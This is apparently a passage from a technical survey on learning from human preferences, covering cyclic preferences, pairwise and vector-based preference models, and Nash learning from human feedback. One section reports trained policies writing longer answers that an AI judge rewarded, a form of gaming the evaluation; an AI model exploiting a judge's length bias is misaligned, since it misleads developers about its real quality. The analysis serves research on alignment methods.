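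No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so a designer needs to know which mistakes in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the three standard models. They assume the learner has unlimited data and ask whether the reward function it infers has the same optimal policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

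| Assumed behaviour | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person still takes the best actions most often | The wrong value of β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, but they have no simple description | The wrong size of bonus |

The Boltzmann model can therefore handle random errors of almost any pattern, but it fails for Alice, who usually goes into the doughnut shop when she reaches its door, even though she would get more from the café.

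If any of the three models assumes the wrong discount rate, or the wrong outcomes for the person's actions, the inferred reward function may have the wrong best policy. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. Their test is strict, because the best policies must be exactly right, but their later work, described earlier, found that even a mild error can do serious damage.

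Modelling someone's impatience correctly isn't always enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1, and can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). On the first day the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. The next day, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

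A person may want to exercise when buying a gym membership but not once they are at the gym. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such conflicts. With any other kind, a designer has to decide what "best for the person" means before a learner can look for the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that even then, behaviour generally contains too little information to identify that policy.

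This is compatible with the finding that biases can make rewards easier to infer, because the two consider different sets of reward functions. The learners that Chan and colleagues tested in small random environments chose among only 64 candidates, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. A learner that starts with a short list has already made strong assumptions about what people want.

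### What comparison labels leave out

Reward models learn from comparisons instead of behaviour, but the same ambiguity arises. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* assumes that

log-odds of choosing X over Y = default + attention × (value of X − value of Y).

The *default* covers anything that favours one answer regardless of its value, such as position or formatting. *Attention* is how strongly the real difference in value affects the choice. Both can vary from pair to pair.

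The proof that labels cannot separate these three influences takes one line. Choose any values and any amounts of attention, and set each pair's default to whatever is left over. In the three-option example, with attention at 1 for every pair, opposite sets of values fit equally well:

| Pair | Log-odds | Default if A, B, C are worth 2, 1, 0 | Default if A, B, C are worth 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
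| A over B | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| B over C | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 2.4 | −1.6 |

More judgements would make the log-odds more precise but would not help to choose between the last two columns.

If we could rule out defaults, perhaps by randomising the order of the answers and standardising their format, every majority would favour the better answer, because attention can shrink or magnify a difference in value but cannot reverse it. Unequal attention therefore could not explain a majority cycle like the one in the three-option example. If the majorities did form a ranking, it would be correct, but the gaps between values would remain unknown. In the earlier example with unequal attention, A, B and C could be worth 100, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0 if judges paid almost no attention to A's advantages.

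An even split is especially hard to interpret, because the two answers may be equally good or one may contain a dangerous error that nobody noticed. Even when judges pay some attention, the number of judgements needed to identify the better answer rises steeply as attention falls. If the better answer wins 55% of the time, identifying it with 95% reliability takes at least 81 judgements. If attention halves, it wins 52.5% of the time and the minimum rises to 324. Helping judges see the difference may therefore be a better use of money than hiring more of them.

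Recording how long people take to choose and where they look could also help. The same paper analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gap between the bars' distances from the target. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to this gap as others'. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but response times carried some, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at for longer. One extra second of looking at a bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement in its angle.

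Participants judged angles rather than stating preferences, and the bars were in plain view. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether response times can distinguish a real tie from a large difference that people overlook. For example, someone who misses an error in a medical answer may reply quickly and confidently.

### Removing cycles from the data

Some developers deal with inconsistent judgements more directly, by deleting them. In Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, the judgements come from a large language model, Qwen2.5-Max, and serve to train a smaller judge. The method has three steps:

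1. For each question, find the groups of answers that cycles connect.
2. Rank the answers in each group by how many others they beat.
3. Delete every verdict that disagrees with this ranking.

This removed about a fifth of the data. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the rest and tested it on answers from seven other language models. On average, 50.5% of the answers belonged to a cycle in its verdicts, compared with 64.3% for a judge trained on all the data and 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max itself. These rates are not comparable with the earlier rates for triples, because a few inconsistent verdicts can place all seven answers in cycles. Deleting a random fifth of the data made almost no difference, so the improvement came from choosing which verdicts to delete.

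The judge became more consistent, but its agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. If the deleted verdicts were mostly mistakes, we might expect a bigger improvement, but there may have been little room for one, since Yu and colleagues cite a rate of agreement between human judges of only 65.7%.

They also describe two causes of cycles. Answers may be so similar that the judge cannot reliably tell them apart, or each may be best by a different criterion, as in the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and brevity. Their method treats both cases the same way. In that example each answer beats one other, so the ranking is a three-way tie. The judge picked a winner in every comparison, so all three verdicts disagree with the ranking and the method deletes them, although none was a mistake.

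Fitting a utility function without deleting anything has a similar effect. Suppose there are five answers, and the better one wins 90% of the time, except that the middle three form a loop in which each beats the next 90% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank the first answer highest and the last lowest, and give the middle three equal scores. Small neural networks that learn to order a list from comparisons behave similarly. They can recover the order when 10% of the choices are random. When the comparisons contain a loop, they still recover the rough order, but the scores near the loop are closer together.

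Equal scores for the middle three answers would be correct if people couldn't tell them apart. But then people should split about evenly, and here they choose the same way 90% of the time. The fitted scores would be equal in either case, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell which case applies.

### Telling an error from a preference

Asking the same question again, as Birnbaum did, separates random errors from stable tendencies, but it can't tell a stable bias from a preference. An AI judge with a stable bias towards longer answers will favour them however often we ask. Yu and colleagues had their judges answer with no randomness, so repeating a question word for word would have produced the same answer even when the choice was close.

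A better test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the choice changes. A developer can point out a false statement that judges overlooked, or, if judges favour whichever answer comes first, swap the order, as Yu and colleagues did. Someone who prefers the doughnut only at the door of the shop can order lunch an hour ahead. A cycle that disappears under such changes was probably an error. The test still relies on the normative assumption that people choose better when they are informed and calm, but few people would dispute it.

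A developer can also show people their own cycle and ask whether they stand by it. Tversky's participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, which suggests that they would have wanted to correct the cycles. But people's answers might depend on how the developer asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which some participants changed their judgment of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Some people may also stand by the cycle. A judge who has seen the whole cycle and still wants the answer that wins on more criteria each time is not making a mistake that more attention would correct.

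## How can a learned model represent cycles, and does it predict better?

An ordinary reward model cannot represent a cycle because it scores each response alone. A model can represent cycles by taking both responses as input together, or by giving each response several numbers instead of one.

### Reading two responses together

A *pairwise preference model* takes a prompt and two responses as one input and predicts which response people prefer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe two designs. One, PairRM, from 2023, joins the prompt and both responses into one text and feeds it to a language model with an added layer that outputs the prediction. The other, from work on Nash learning, instructs a language model to act as an expert rater of summaries and answer "1" or "2".

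Such a model's prediction for A against B does not constrain its predictions for the other pairs, so it can in principle match any percentages, including the 90%, 60% and 60% of the three-option example. But its predictions for a single pair can be inconsistent. A language model processes text from left to right and treats the two positions differently, so it might give A a 70% chance of beating B when A comes first and 55% when A comes second. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues say the predictions remain highly asymmetric. Averaging the predictions for both orders fixes this but takes twice the computation.

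The number of comparisons adds even more computation. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 45 runs of the model for 10 responses and 4,950 for 100. A reward model needs only one run per response.

### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model also needs only one run per response. It gives each response a *vector*, which is a short list of numbers, and then calculates every preference from the vectors by simple arithmetic. If X has the numbers x₁ and x₂, and Y has y₁ and y₂, then

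log-odds that X beats Y = x₁ × y₂ − x₂ × y₁.

Swapping X and Y changes only the sign of the result, a property called *skew-symmetry*. The predicted probabilities that X beats Y and that Y beats X therefore always sum to 100%, and a response has a 50% chance against itself.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the second number is 1 for every response. The formula then becomes x₁ − y₁, a difference between two scores. If we draw the vectors as points on a plane, they all lie on one straight line.

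Cycles become possible when the points surround the centre of the plane. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1 around it. The log-odds that X beats Y then equal the sine of the anticlockwise angle from X to Y, so each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%.

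Points at different distances from the centre can reproduce the three-option example too. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 2.2) and C be (−0.18, −0.4):

| Pair | Calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 2.2 − 0 × 0 | 2.2 |
| B over C | 0 × (−0.4) − 2.2 × (−0.18) | 0.4 |
| C over A | (−0.18) × 0 − (−0.4) × 1 | 0.4 |

Two numbers per response are enough to represent any preferences among three responses, but larger sets can need longer vectors. Each additional pair of numbers adds another plane, and the model sums the log-odds from all the planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2K numbers can represent any preferences among K responses. Their proof stores each response's log-odds against all the others in its own vector, like a lookup table. It therefore does not show whether short vectors can fit real preferences, or whether the model can predict comparisons outside its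 training data. Their experiments used vectors of two to eight numbers.

In the implementation, a language model processes the prompt and one response, and an added layer outputs the vector. Another layer, the *scale gate*, uses only the prompt to set each plane's weight. Training uses the same logistic loss as a reward model.

Zhang and colleagues also fix the length of every vector at 1 to keep training stable, which again limits the preferences the model can represent. With two numbers per response, the largest log-odds in a cycle of three can't exceed the sum of the other two. The three-option example exceeds this limit, because 2.2 is more than 0.4 + 0.4, so it needs vectors of four numbers.

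*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory that allows cycles. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) describes an earlier model, Blade-Chest (2016), which predicts the results of games. It gives each player a "blade" vector and a "chest" vector, combines them by the same kind of product, and adds an ordinary score for each player.

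### Adding a score back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, make a similar addition to the General Preference Model. In their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model,

log-odds that X beats Y = (score of X − score of Y) + result from the vectors.

Their reason is that the General Preference Model can fail to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth is better than all of them. If each response is a vector of two numbers, the fourth beats only responses less than half a turn ahead of it. The three in the cycle are spread all the way round the centre, so no half-turn contains them all, and the fourth cannot beat all three. Changing the lengths of the vectors would not help, because length affects the size of a win but not who wins.

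Huang and colleagues' proof shows that four numbers per response are enough for this example. The three mediocre answers form their cycle in the first plane, where the fourth answer is at the centre and has no effect. In the second plane, the three share one point and the fourth is a quarter-turn behind it, so the fourth beats all three.

Huang and colleagues also claim that, for vectors of any length, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member. Their proof shows this only for particular vectors. Other vectors can represent the same preferences and allow such a response, as in the four-number example. The claim does hold if the model must match the exact percentages. Suppose five responses are arranged in a ring and each beats the next two 70% of the time. Matching these percentages requires all four numbers in each vector. The log-odds of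 any sixth response against the five must then sum to zero, so it cannot beat them all.

A separate score solves this problem, because the best response can have a high score. The hybrid is still a special case of the General Preference Model with two more numbers per response, the score and a constant. Its advantage is therefore that training may find a winner more easily, not that it can represent more. Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial sets of four responses, in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The hybrid identified the winner sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response, and its final accuracy was higher. A General Preference Model with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

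The Hodge decomposition splits log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part. The two parts of the hybrid formula match this split only if the vectors average to zero, which training does not ensure. In one trained model the average vector was (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The vector part therefore contained some of the ranking, so a developer cannot use its size to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

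### Accuracy on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues first tested their General Preference Model on four datasets made entirely of cycles. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% correctly in one and 62% to 63% in the others.

A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the highest accuracy a Bradley-Terry model can reach on such data is 67%. The reward model came close to that in three of the four datasets. According to the paper, the model behaves like a random guess, but its accuracy should be compared with the 67% maximum instead.

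Zhang and colleagues built the cycles from existing ratings of UltraFeedback responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions, not from anyone's choices between responses. They switched criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness, and kept the triples in which this produced a cycle. Neither model's input included the criterion used for each pair, so this is an extreme case of hidden context.

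The datasets were also small, with 216 to 363 examples each, and training went through them 50 times. The test used different pairs from the same datasets. Since every triple was a cycle, any two of its comparisons determined the third. The perfect scores confirm that the model can learn cycles when the data contain little else, but they are not evidence that it would find the occasional real cycle among thousands of ordinary, noisy judgements.

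### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

RewardBench is a more ordinary test, in which a model picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Both research groups trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons and reported the following average accuracies. The vector models' figures are for whichever vector length scored best.

| Base model | Tested by | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
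|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |

The General Preference Model's largest gain over a Bradley-Terry model was 7.4 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues measured with the 2-billion-parameter base model. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the gain was 1.2 points, mainly because their Bradley-Terry model scored almost five points higher than Zhang and colleagues' did. With the larger base model, the gain was about one point or less in both studies.

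On RewardBench 2, where a model usually picks the one good response out of four, the General Preference Model had almost no advantage over Bradley-Terry. Its best average with the smaller base model was 56.4%, against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry, and the two tied at 70.1% with the larger one. The hybrid reached 57.6% and 71.0%. With the larger base model and two-number vectors, it gained about four points on factual accuracy and lost about four on mathematics.

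The 0.9-point gain with the larger model is hard to interpret, because when Huang and colleagues removed individual parts of the hybrid's design, such as the fixed vector length, its average changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 points. They also highlight the hybrid's performance on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% against 73.5%, a difference of one correct answer out of 102.

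Neither RewardBench nor RewardBench 2 tests for cycles. A RewardBench question contains one better response and one worse one, and a single pair cannot form a cycle. In RewardBench 2, the model has to rank the good response above the bad ones, but the order of the bad ones doesn't matter. A reward model that gives each response one score could therefore get every question right on both benchmarks.

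The vector models' higher scores must come from something other than predicting cycles in the test questions. These models have more adjustable numbers, and the scale gate lets them adapt to the prompt. When Huang and colleagues removed the gate from the smaller hybrid, its average on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.6% to 56.5%, losing about two-thirds of its lead over Bradley-Terry. Another possibility is that inconsistent training labels distort a single score more than they distort a vector. Testing whether these models predict real cycles would require the same repeated human judgements as counting cycles.

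### What happens after policy training

Developers care less about a preference model's accuracy than about the policy it is used to train. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train Llama 3 8B for three rounds. In each round, the language model wrote several responses to each prompt, the preference model compared them, and training made the language model more likely to produce the responses that did well on average. Of the two training methods, SPPO averages a response's chances of winning and GPO averages its log-odds of winning.

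They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled* win rate that corrects for this. Before training, both rates were about 23%. After the third round they were as follows, with BT for Bradley-Terry and GPM for the General Preference Model:

| Preference model | Training method | Raw, BT | Raw, GPM | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
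|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 17% |
| 2B | GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 20% |
| 8B | SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 22% |
| 8B | GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 65% |

In every row, the General Preference Model had the higher raw win rate but the lower length-controlled win rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its vectors may better capture the value of thorough answers that deal with several aspects of a question. A simpler explanation, that the policy learned to write longer answers and the judge rewarded length, fits the figures at least as well.

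Two other results support the simpler explanation. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the training method for length and ran one round, the length-controlled win rates were almost identical, at 45.55% for the General Preference Model and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the policy with the longest answers scored 7.54 after three rounds, below both its Bradley-Terry counterpart (8.26) and the untrained model (8.03).

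Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o mini as the judge. These are their length-controlled win rates after three rounds, from a starting point of 33.13%:

| Preference model | 2B version | 8B version |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08% | 40.56% |
| General Preference Model | 40.25% | 41.14% |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.00% | 40.62% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.75% | 41.90% |

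Here the General Preference Model did slightly better than Bradley-Terry even after the correction for length. The hybrid's gain was substantial with the smaller preference model. With the larger one, it was negligible when the weights were fixed and 1.3 points when they changed. The gain was also larger with the smaller model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where the hybrid with changing weights won 46.8% compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger model, the figures were 44.7% and 43.7%. Huang and colleagues also used the smaller preference models to train a different policy, Gemma 2 9B, which scored 52.2% on AlpacaEval when trained with the hybrid and 48.8% when trained with Bradley-Terry. To check the judge, they had a person label 500 pairs of answers, and GPT-4o mini's choices matched 88% of the labels.

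The changing weights are the most revealing part of the experiment. In round t, training multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t:

| Round | Weight on scores | Weight on vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The most successful version therefore gave the vectors no weight in the first round and less than half their normal weight after that. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule, so that training began with the vectors alone, the win rate with the larger preference model fell from 41.90% to 38.66%, which is lower than plain Bradley-Terry's. Most of the useful signal for training seems to be in the scores.

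### Harder fitting and more noise

Bradley-Terry scores are easy to fit because the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data, is concave. A program that keeps adjusting the scores to increase it will therefore reach the best fit instead of getting stuck at a worse one. Makhijani and Ugander prove that if a model calculates each probability from the parameters of the two options, it cannot both have a concave log-likelihood and represent cycles.

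A model cannot represent a cycle if its log-probability of a win is concave in the winner's and loser's parameters together. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Each option wins once and loses once, so the average of the three winners' parameters equals the average of the three losers', and both describe the same imaginary option. By concavity, the log-probability that this option beats an exact copy of itself is at least the average of the three original log-probabilities. It would therefore beat the copy more than half the time, which is impossible.

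The theorem matters most for small statistical models. The likelihood of a reward model built on a language model already lacks a single peak, because the scores depend in a complicated way on billions of weights, yet developers train such models successfully. Even in small models the difficulty can be manageable. Makhijani and Ugander fitted three models that allow cycles to nine datasets, with five restarts for each, and the different solutions fitted almost equally well.

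A separate parameter for every pair of options would avoid the theorem, but such a model could not predict new comparisons.

A more general danger is fitting noise, because the cyclic component can have many more free numbers than the scores. Singh and Davidov show that for K options the scores have K − 1 free numbers and the cyclic component has (K − 1)(K − 2)/2. That is 9 against 36 for 10 options, and 99 against 4,851 for 100. With few judgements per pair, much of the apparent cyclic component will be due to chance, as it was in the Chatbot Arena votes. Short vectors reduce the risk because they allow only some of the possible cyclic patterns.

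Cycles may also be too rare in real data for the extra flexibility to improve predictions much. Makhijani and Ugander counted the triples whose majorities formed a cycle in data from seven elections, ratings of 100 jokes, and matches between 35 characters in the video game Street Fighter. Three of the elections had none. The jokes had 90 cycles among 161,700 triples, or 0.06%, and Street Fighter had 476 among 6,545, or 7%. We might expect more cycles in a fighting game, because one character's strengths can be especially effective against another's weaknesses.

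The cycles in a fitted model are also an unreliable guide to those in the data. For the jokes, the Blade-Chest model predicted an average of 142 cycles, more than the data contained. Makhijani and Ugander's own model, in which each option has three scores and the one ahead on at least two wins, predicted 49. Its typical error on held-out comparisons was also about a third smaller. For Street Fighter, both models predicted fewer than half as many cycles as the data showed.

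Singh and Davidov start from ordinary scores and add only the loops of three that the data clearly require. They test whether scores alone fit adequately and, if not, add loops in stages until the remaining misfit could be due to chance. In their simulations, the LASSO, a standard method for choosing a few variables from many, tended to include too many loops. A stricter version of their own method kept the model smaller but could miss real loops when there were few comparisons.

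## What should a system optimise when no utility function fits?

Ordinary policy training needs a best response to aim for, and a cycle of preferences doesn't have one. Whichever of A, B and C a system picks in the three-option example, most people prefer one of the others. If the system keeps switching to a response that people prefer to its current one, it goes from A to C to B and back to A, and never stops.

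A reward model gives A the highest fitted score, so a system that maximises this score with no penalty for diverging from the starting model will always answer A. The alternative is to use the pairwise preferences directly and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### A policy that nothing beats

We can compare two policies by drawing one response from each and asking a randomly chosen person which is better. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that, used as a policy, wins at least half of these comparisons against any other policy.

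For a finite set of responses, at least one such lottery always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each submit a lottery, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that each player has a lottery that guarantees winning at least half the time. If both players use one, neither can gain by changing, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras and Fishburn in voting theory, and note that researchers studying learning from comparisons later rediscovered it as the *von Neumann winner*.

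In the three-option example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. Each response must win exactly half of its comparisons with the lottery. None can win more, and if one won less, the lottery would win less than half against itself, which is impossible. A is 40 points above an even split against B and 10 points below it against C, so 40b = 10c. The same reasoning for B gives 10c = 40a, and for C it gives 10a = 10b. The lottery is therefore A with probability 1/6, B with 1/6 and C with 2/3. The table checks this:

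| Response | Against A (1/6) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (2/3) | Against the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Every other policy is a mixture of these three responses, so it also wins exactly half the time.

### Should A's 90% win count in its favour?

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*, so a big win for A over B raises C's probability. Only B beats C, and B loses so heavily to A that a rival policy can't rely on it.

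If A beat B only 60% of the time, the lottery would give each response a 33% probability. Raising A's win rate against B to 90% makes A more popular but halves its probability to 17%. Under the Borda score, which fitted scores follow, the same change instead moves A from a three-way tie into first place.

The right treatment depends on what the answer competes against. A wins 65% of the time against an alternative drawn at random from the other two, while a response drawn from the lottery wins only 50%. But a rival who knew that a system always answered A could answer C and win 60% of the time, and no rival can gain such an advantage over the lottery. This protection is valuable to a developer competing for head-to-head votes, but less so to someone who asks a chatbot a question and sees one answer.

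The lottery also handles exact duplicates better than the fitted scores do. Nine equally good versions of C reversed the whole order of the fitted scores, but in the lottery, exact copies split C's probability of 2/3 and leave the probabilities of A and B unchanged. Halpern and colleagues warn that this holds only for exact copies. Near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

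### When the policy mixes responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two responses tie, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response if there is a Condorcet winner and otherwise mixes at least three responses. It uses only responses from the top tier. It uses all the responses in a top tier of three, but can leave some out of a larger one. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the policy chooses three of them with probability one third each and never chooses the fourth.

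They argue that this preserves minority preferences because, under their random models, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. But the policy mixes responses because of cycles, not because people disagree. Among the three colours, it always chooses blue, which three of the five people rank first and the other two rank last. A response that beats every other by 51% to 49% would also get all the probability. A developer who wants each group to get its preferred answer some of the time needs a different objective.

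### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. They first train a pairwise preference model, then look for the equilibrium of a game in which a policy's payoff is

chance of winning − λ × own distance from the starting model + λ × opponent's distance,

where λ sets the penalty, as in ordinary policy training. With this penalty there is exactly one equilibrium.

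Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the starting model by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of their probabilities, then rescaling.
2. Estimate each response's chance of beating a response drawn from this blend.
3. Make each response's new probability proportional to its probability in the blend times exp(η × that chance), where η sets the size of the step.

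Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often. Against the first blend, A wins 60% of the time, C 50% and B 40%. With η at 1, one step changes their probabilities to 37%, 33% and 30%. As A becomes more common, C meets it more often and wins more, so C eventually overtakes it. The policy settles at a point that depends on the penalty:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% |
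| 0.01 | 19% | 15% | 66% |
| 0 (the maximal lottery) | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Munos and colleagues also argue for training against preferences directly because an ideal preference model, unlike fitted scores, does not depend on which responses people happened to compare. Developers can therefore keep using it as the policy changes.

The other is that maximising a score and maximising the chance of winning can differ even when Bradley-Terry scores fit perfectly. Take three responses with strengths 9, 2 and 1, each scored by the natural log of its strength, and suppose the policy must give the weakest twice as often as the strongest, as a heavy penalty might require. A policy that gives the strongest a third of the time and the weakest two-thirds of the time has an average score of 0.73, while one that always gives the middle response has a score of 0.69. Yet the second policy wins 50.5% of comparisons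 against the first.

They tested the method on summaries of online posts. With 92,820 human comparisons for training, a 3-billion-parameter preference model reached about 78% accuracy, and a reward model of the same size reached 76%. They then trained smaller language models for 10,000 steps and had a much larger one, PaLM 2, judge 2,000 comparisons between each pair of trained policies. These are the win rates against a policy trained with the reward model:

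| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 14.8% |

The policy with a 12.5% weight beat all 13 others in the experiment, including the starting model. But its neighbour in the table did eight points worse, which the sampling error of about two points can't easily explain, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is superior, since the two rely on different learned models and they did not tune the settings closely. The win rates also don't show that representing cycles helped, because a slightly more accurate preference model could improve the policy without representing any.

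### Self-play and convergence

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is *self-play*, where a response's reward is its chance of beating another response from the current policy. SPPO, one of the training methods in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, uses self-play. When preferences form a cycle, though, the policy can cycle too. When it mostly gives A, training favours C. Once C is common, training favours B, and then A again. The average of all the policies during training can approach the equilibrium even though the latest policy does not.

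Keeping every past policy in order to use their average is expensive with language models. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium. They prove that after T steps its distance from the equilibrium, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most

8 / (λ² × (T + 1)).

MTPO, a 2024 method for longer conversations, also converges in this way, but its speed depends on the smallest probability that the starting model assigns to any response it can produce, which is tiny for a language model.

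The guarantee for Nash-MD assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. The version for language models adjusts a neural network's weights and blends the two models one word or word fragment at a time, which only approximates the blend in the theorem. Even for the idealised algorithm, the experiments' penalty of 0.008 gives a bound of 12.5 after 10,000 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the trained policies were close to an equilibrium.

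Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, return to averaging for a small set of fixed responses. Their system saves its policy before every comparison and can later answer a user by picking one of the saved policies at random. They prove that the largest advantage any rival can have over the result shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If one response in each pair comes from the current policy, the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows with m − 1 for m responses, instead of m(m − 1)/2, which is a third as many for six responses.

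### How much average utility can each method lose?

No lottery based on pairwise percentages can fully account for how much people care. *Distortion* measures the resulting loss as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the learned policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people could be getting only a fifth of the achievable average utility.

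*Distortion of AI Alignment* calculates distortion for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices each fit a Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of a choice are β times the difference in utility, so a higher β means more reliable choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many responses. This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5.0 when β is 10.

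The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first response has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. But the minority chooses the first response 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The data therefore don't show which response has the highest average utility, and choosing any other reduces average utility by a factor of 2.5. More reliable judges make the problem worse, because they almost always choose the response they prefer, even when the difference is small.

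Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the rivals that the equilibrium must hold to an even split, and an even split can hide a utility gap no larger than the formula above. For large β, the results are:

| Method | Distortion with no penalty | Distortion when the policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
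| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible guarantee | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exponential figure comes from an extreme case. With β at 10, suppose one person in 5,000 values response Y at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. X and Y both lose to Z nearly every time, but Y loses slightly less often because the few people who value it almost always prefer it to Z. If almost all comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X. If the starting model also almost never produces Z, the policy is limited to X and Y, and training leads it to produce Y. Its average utility is then about 500 times lower than if it produced X.

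In ordinary training, the starting model usually writes the responses that people compare, so Z would rarely appear in the data. A reward model's worst-case distortion is then at least about β, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how much higher it can be. If developers choose which pairs people compare, the distortion can be unlimited.

These bounds support Nash learning only if everybody has a utility function, so they apply to cycles that come from combining different people's preferences, not to a single judge with cyclic preferences. The utilities must also be comparable between people, and Broome denies that choices can provide such utilities. The bounds describe the worst case, which may be far from the typical one.

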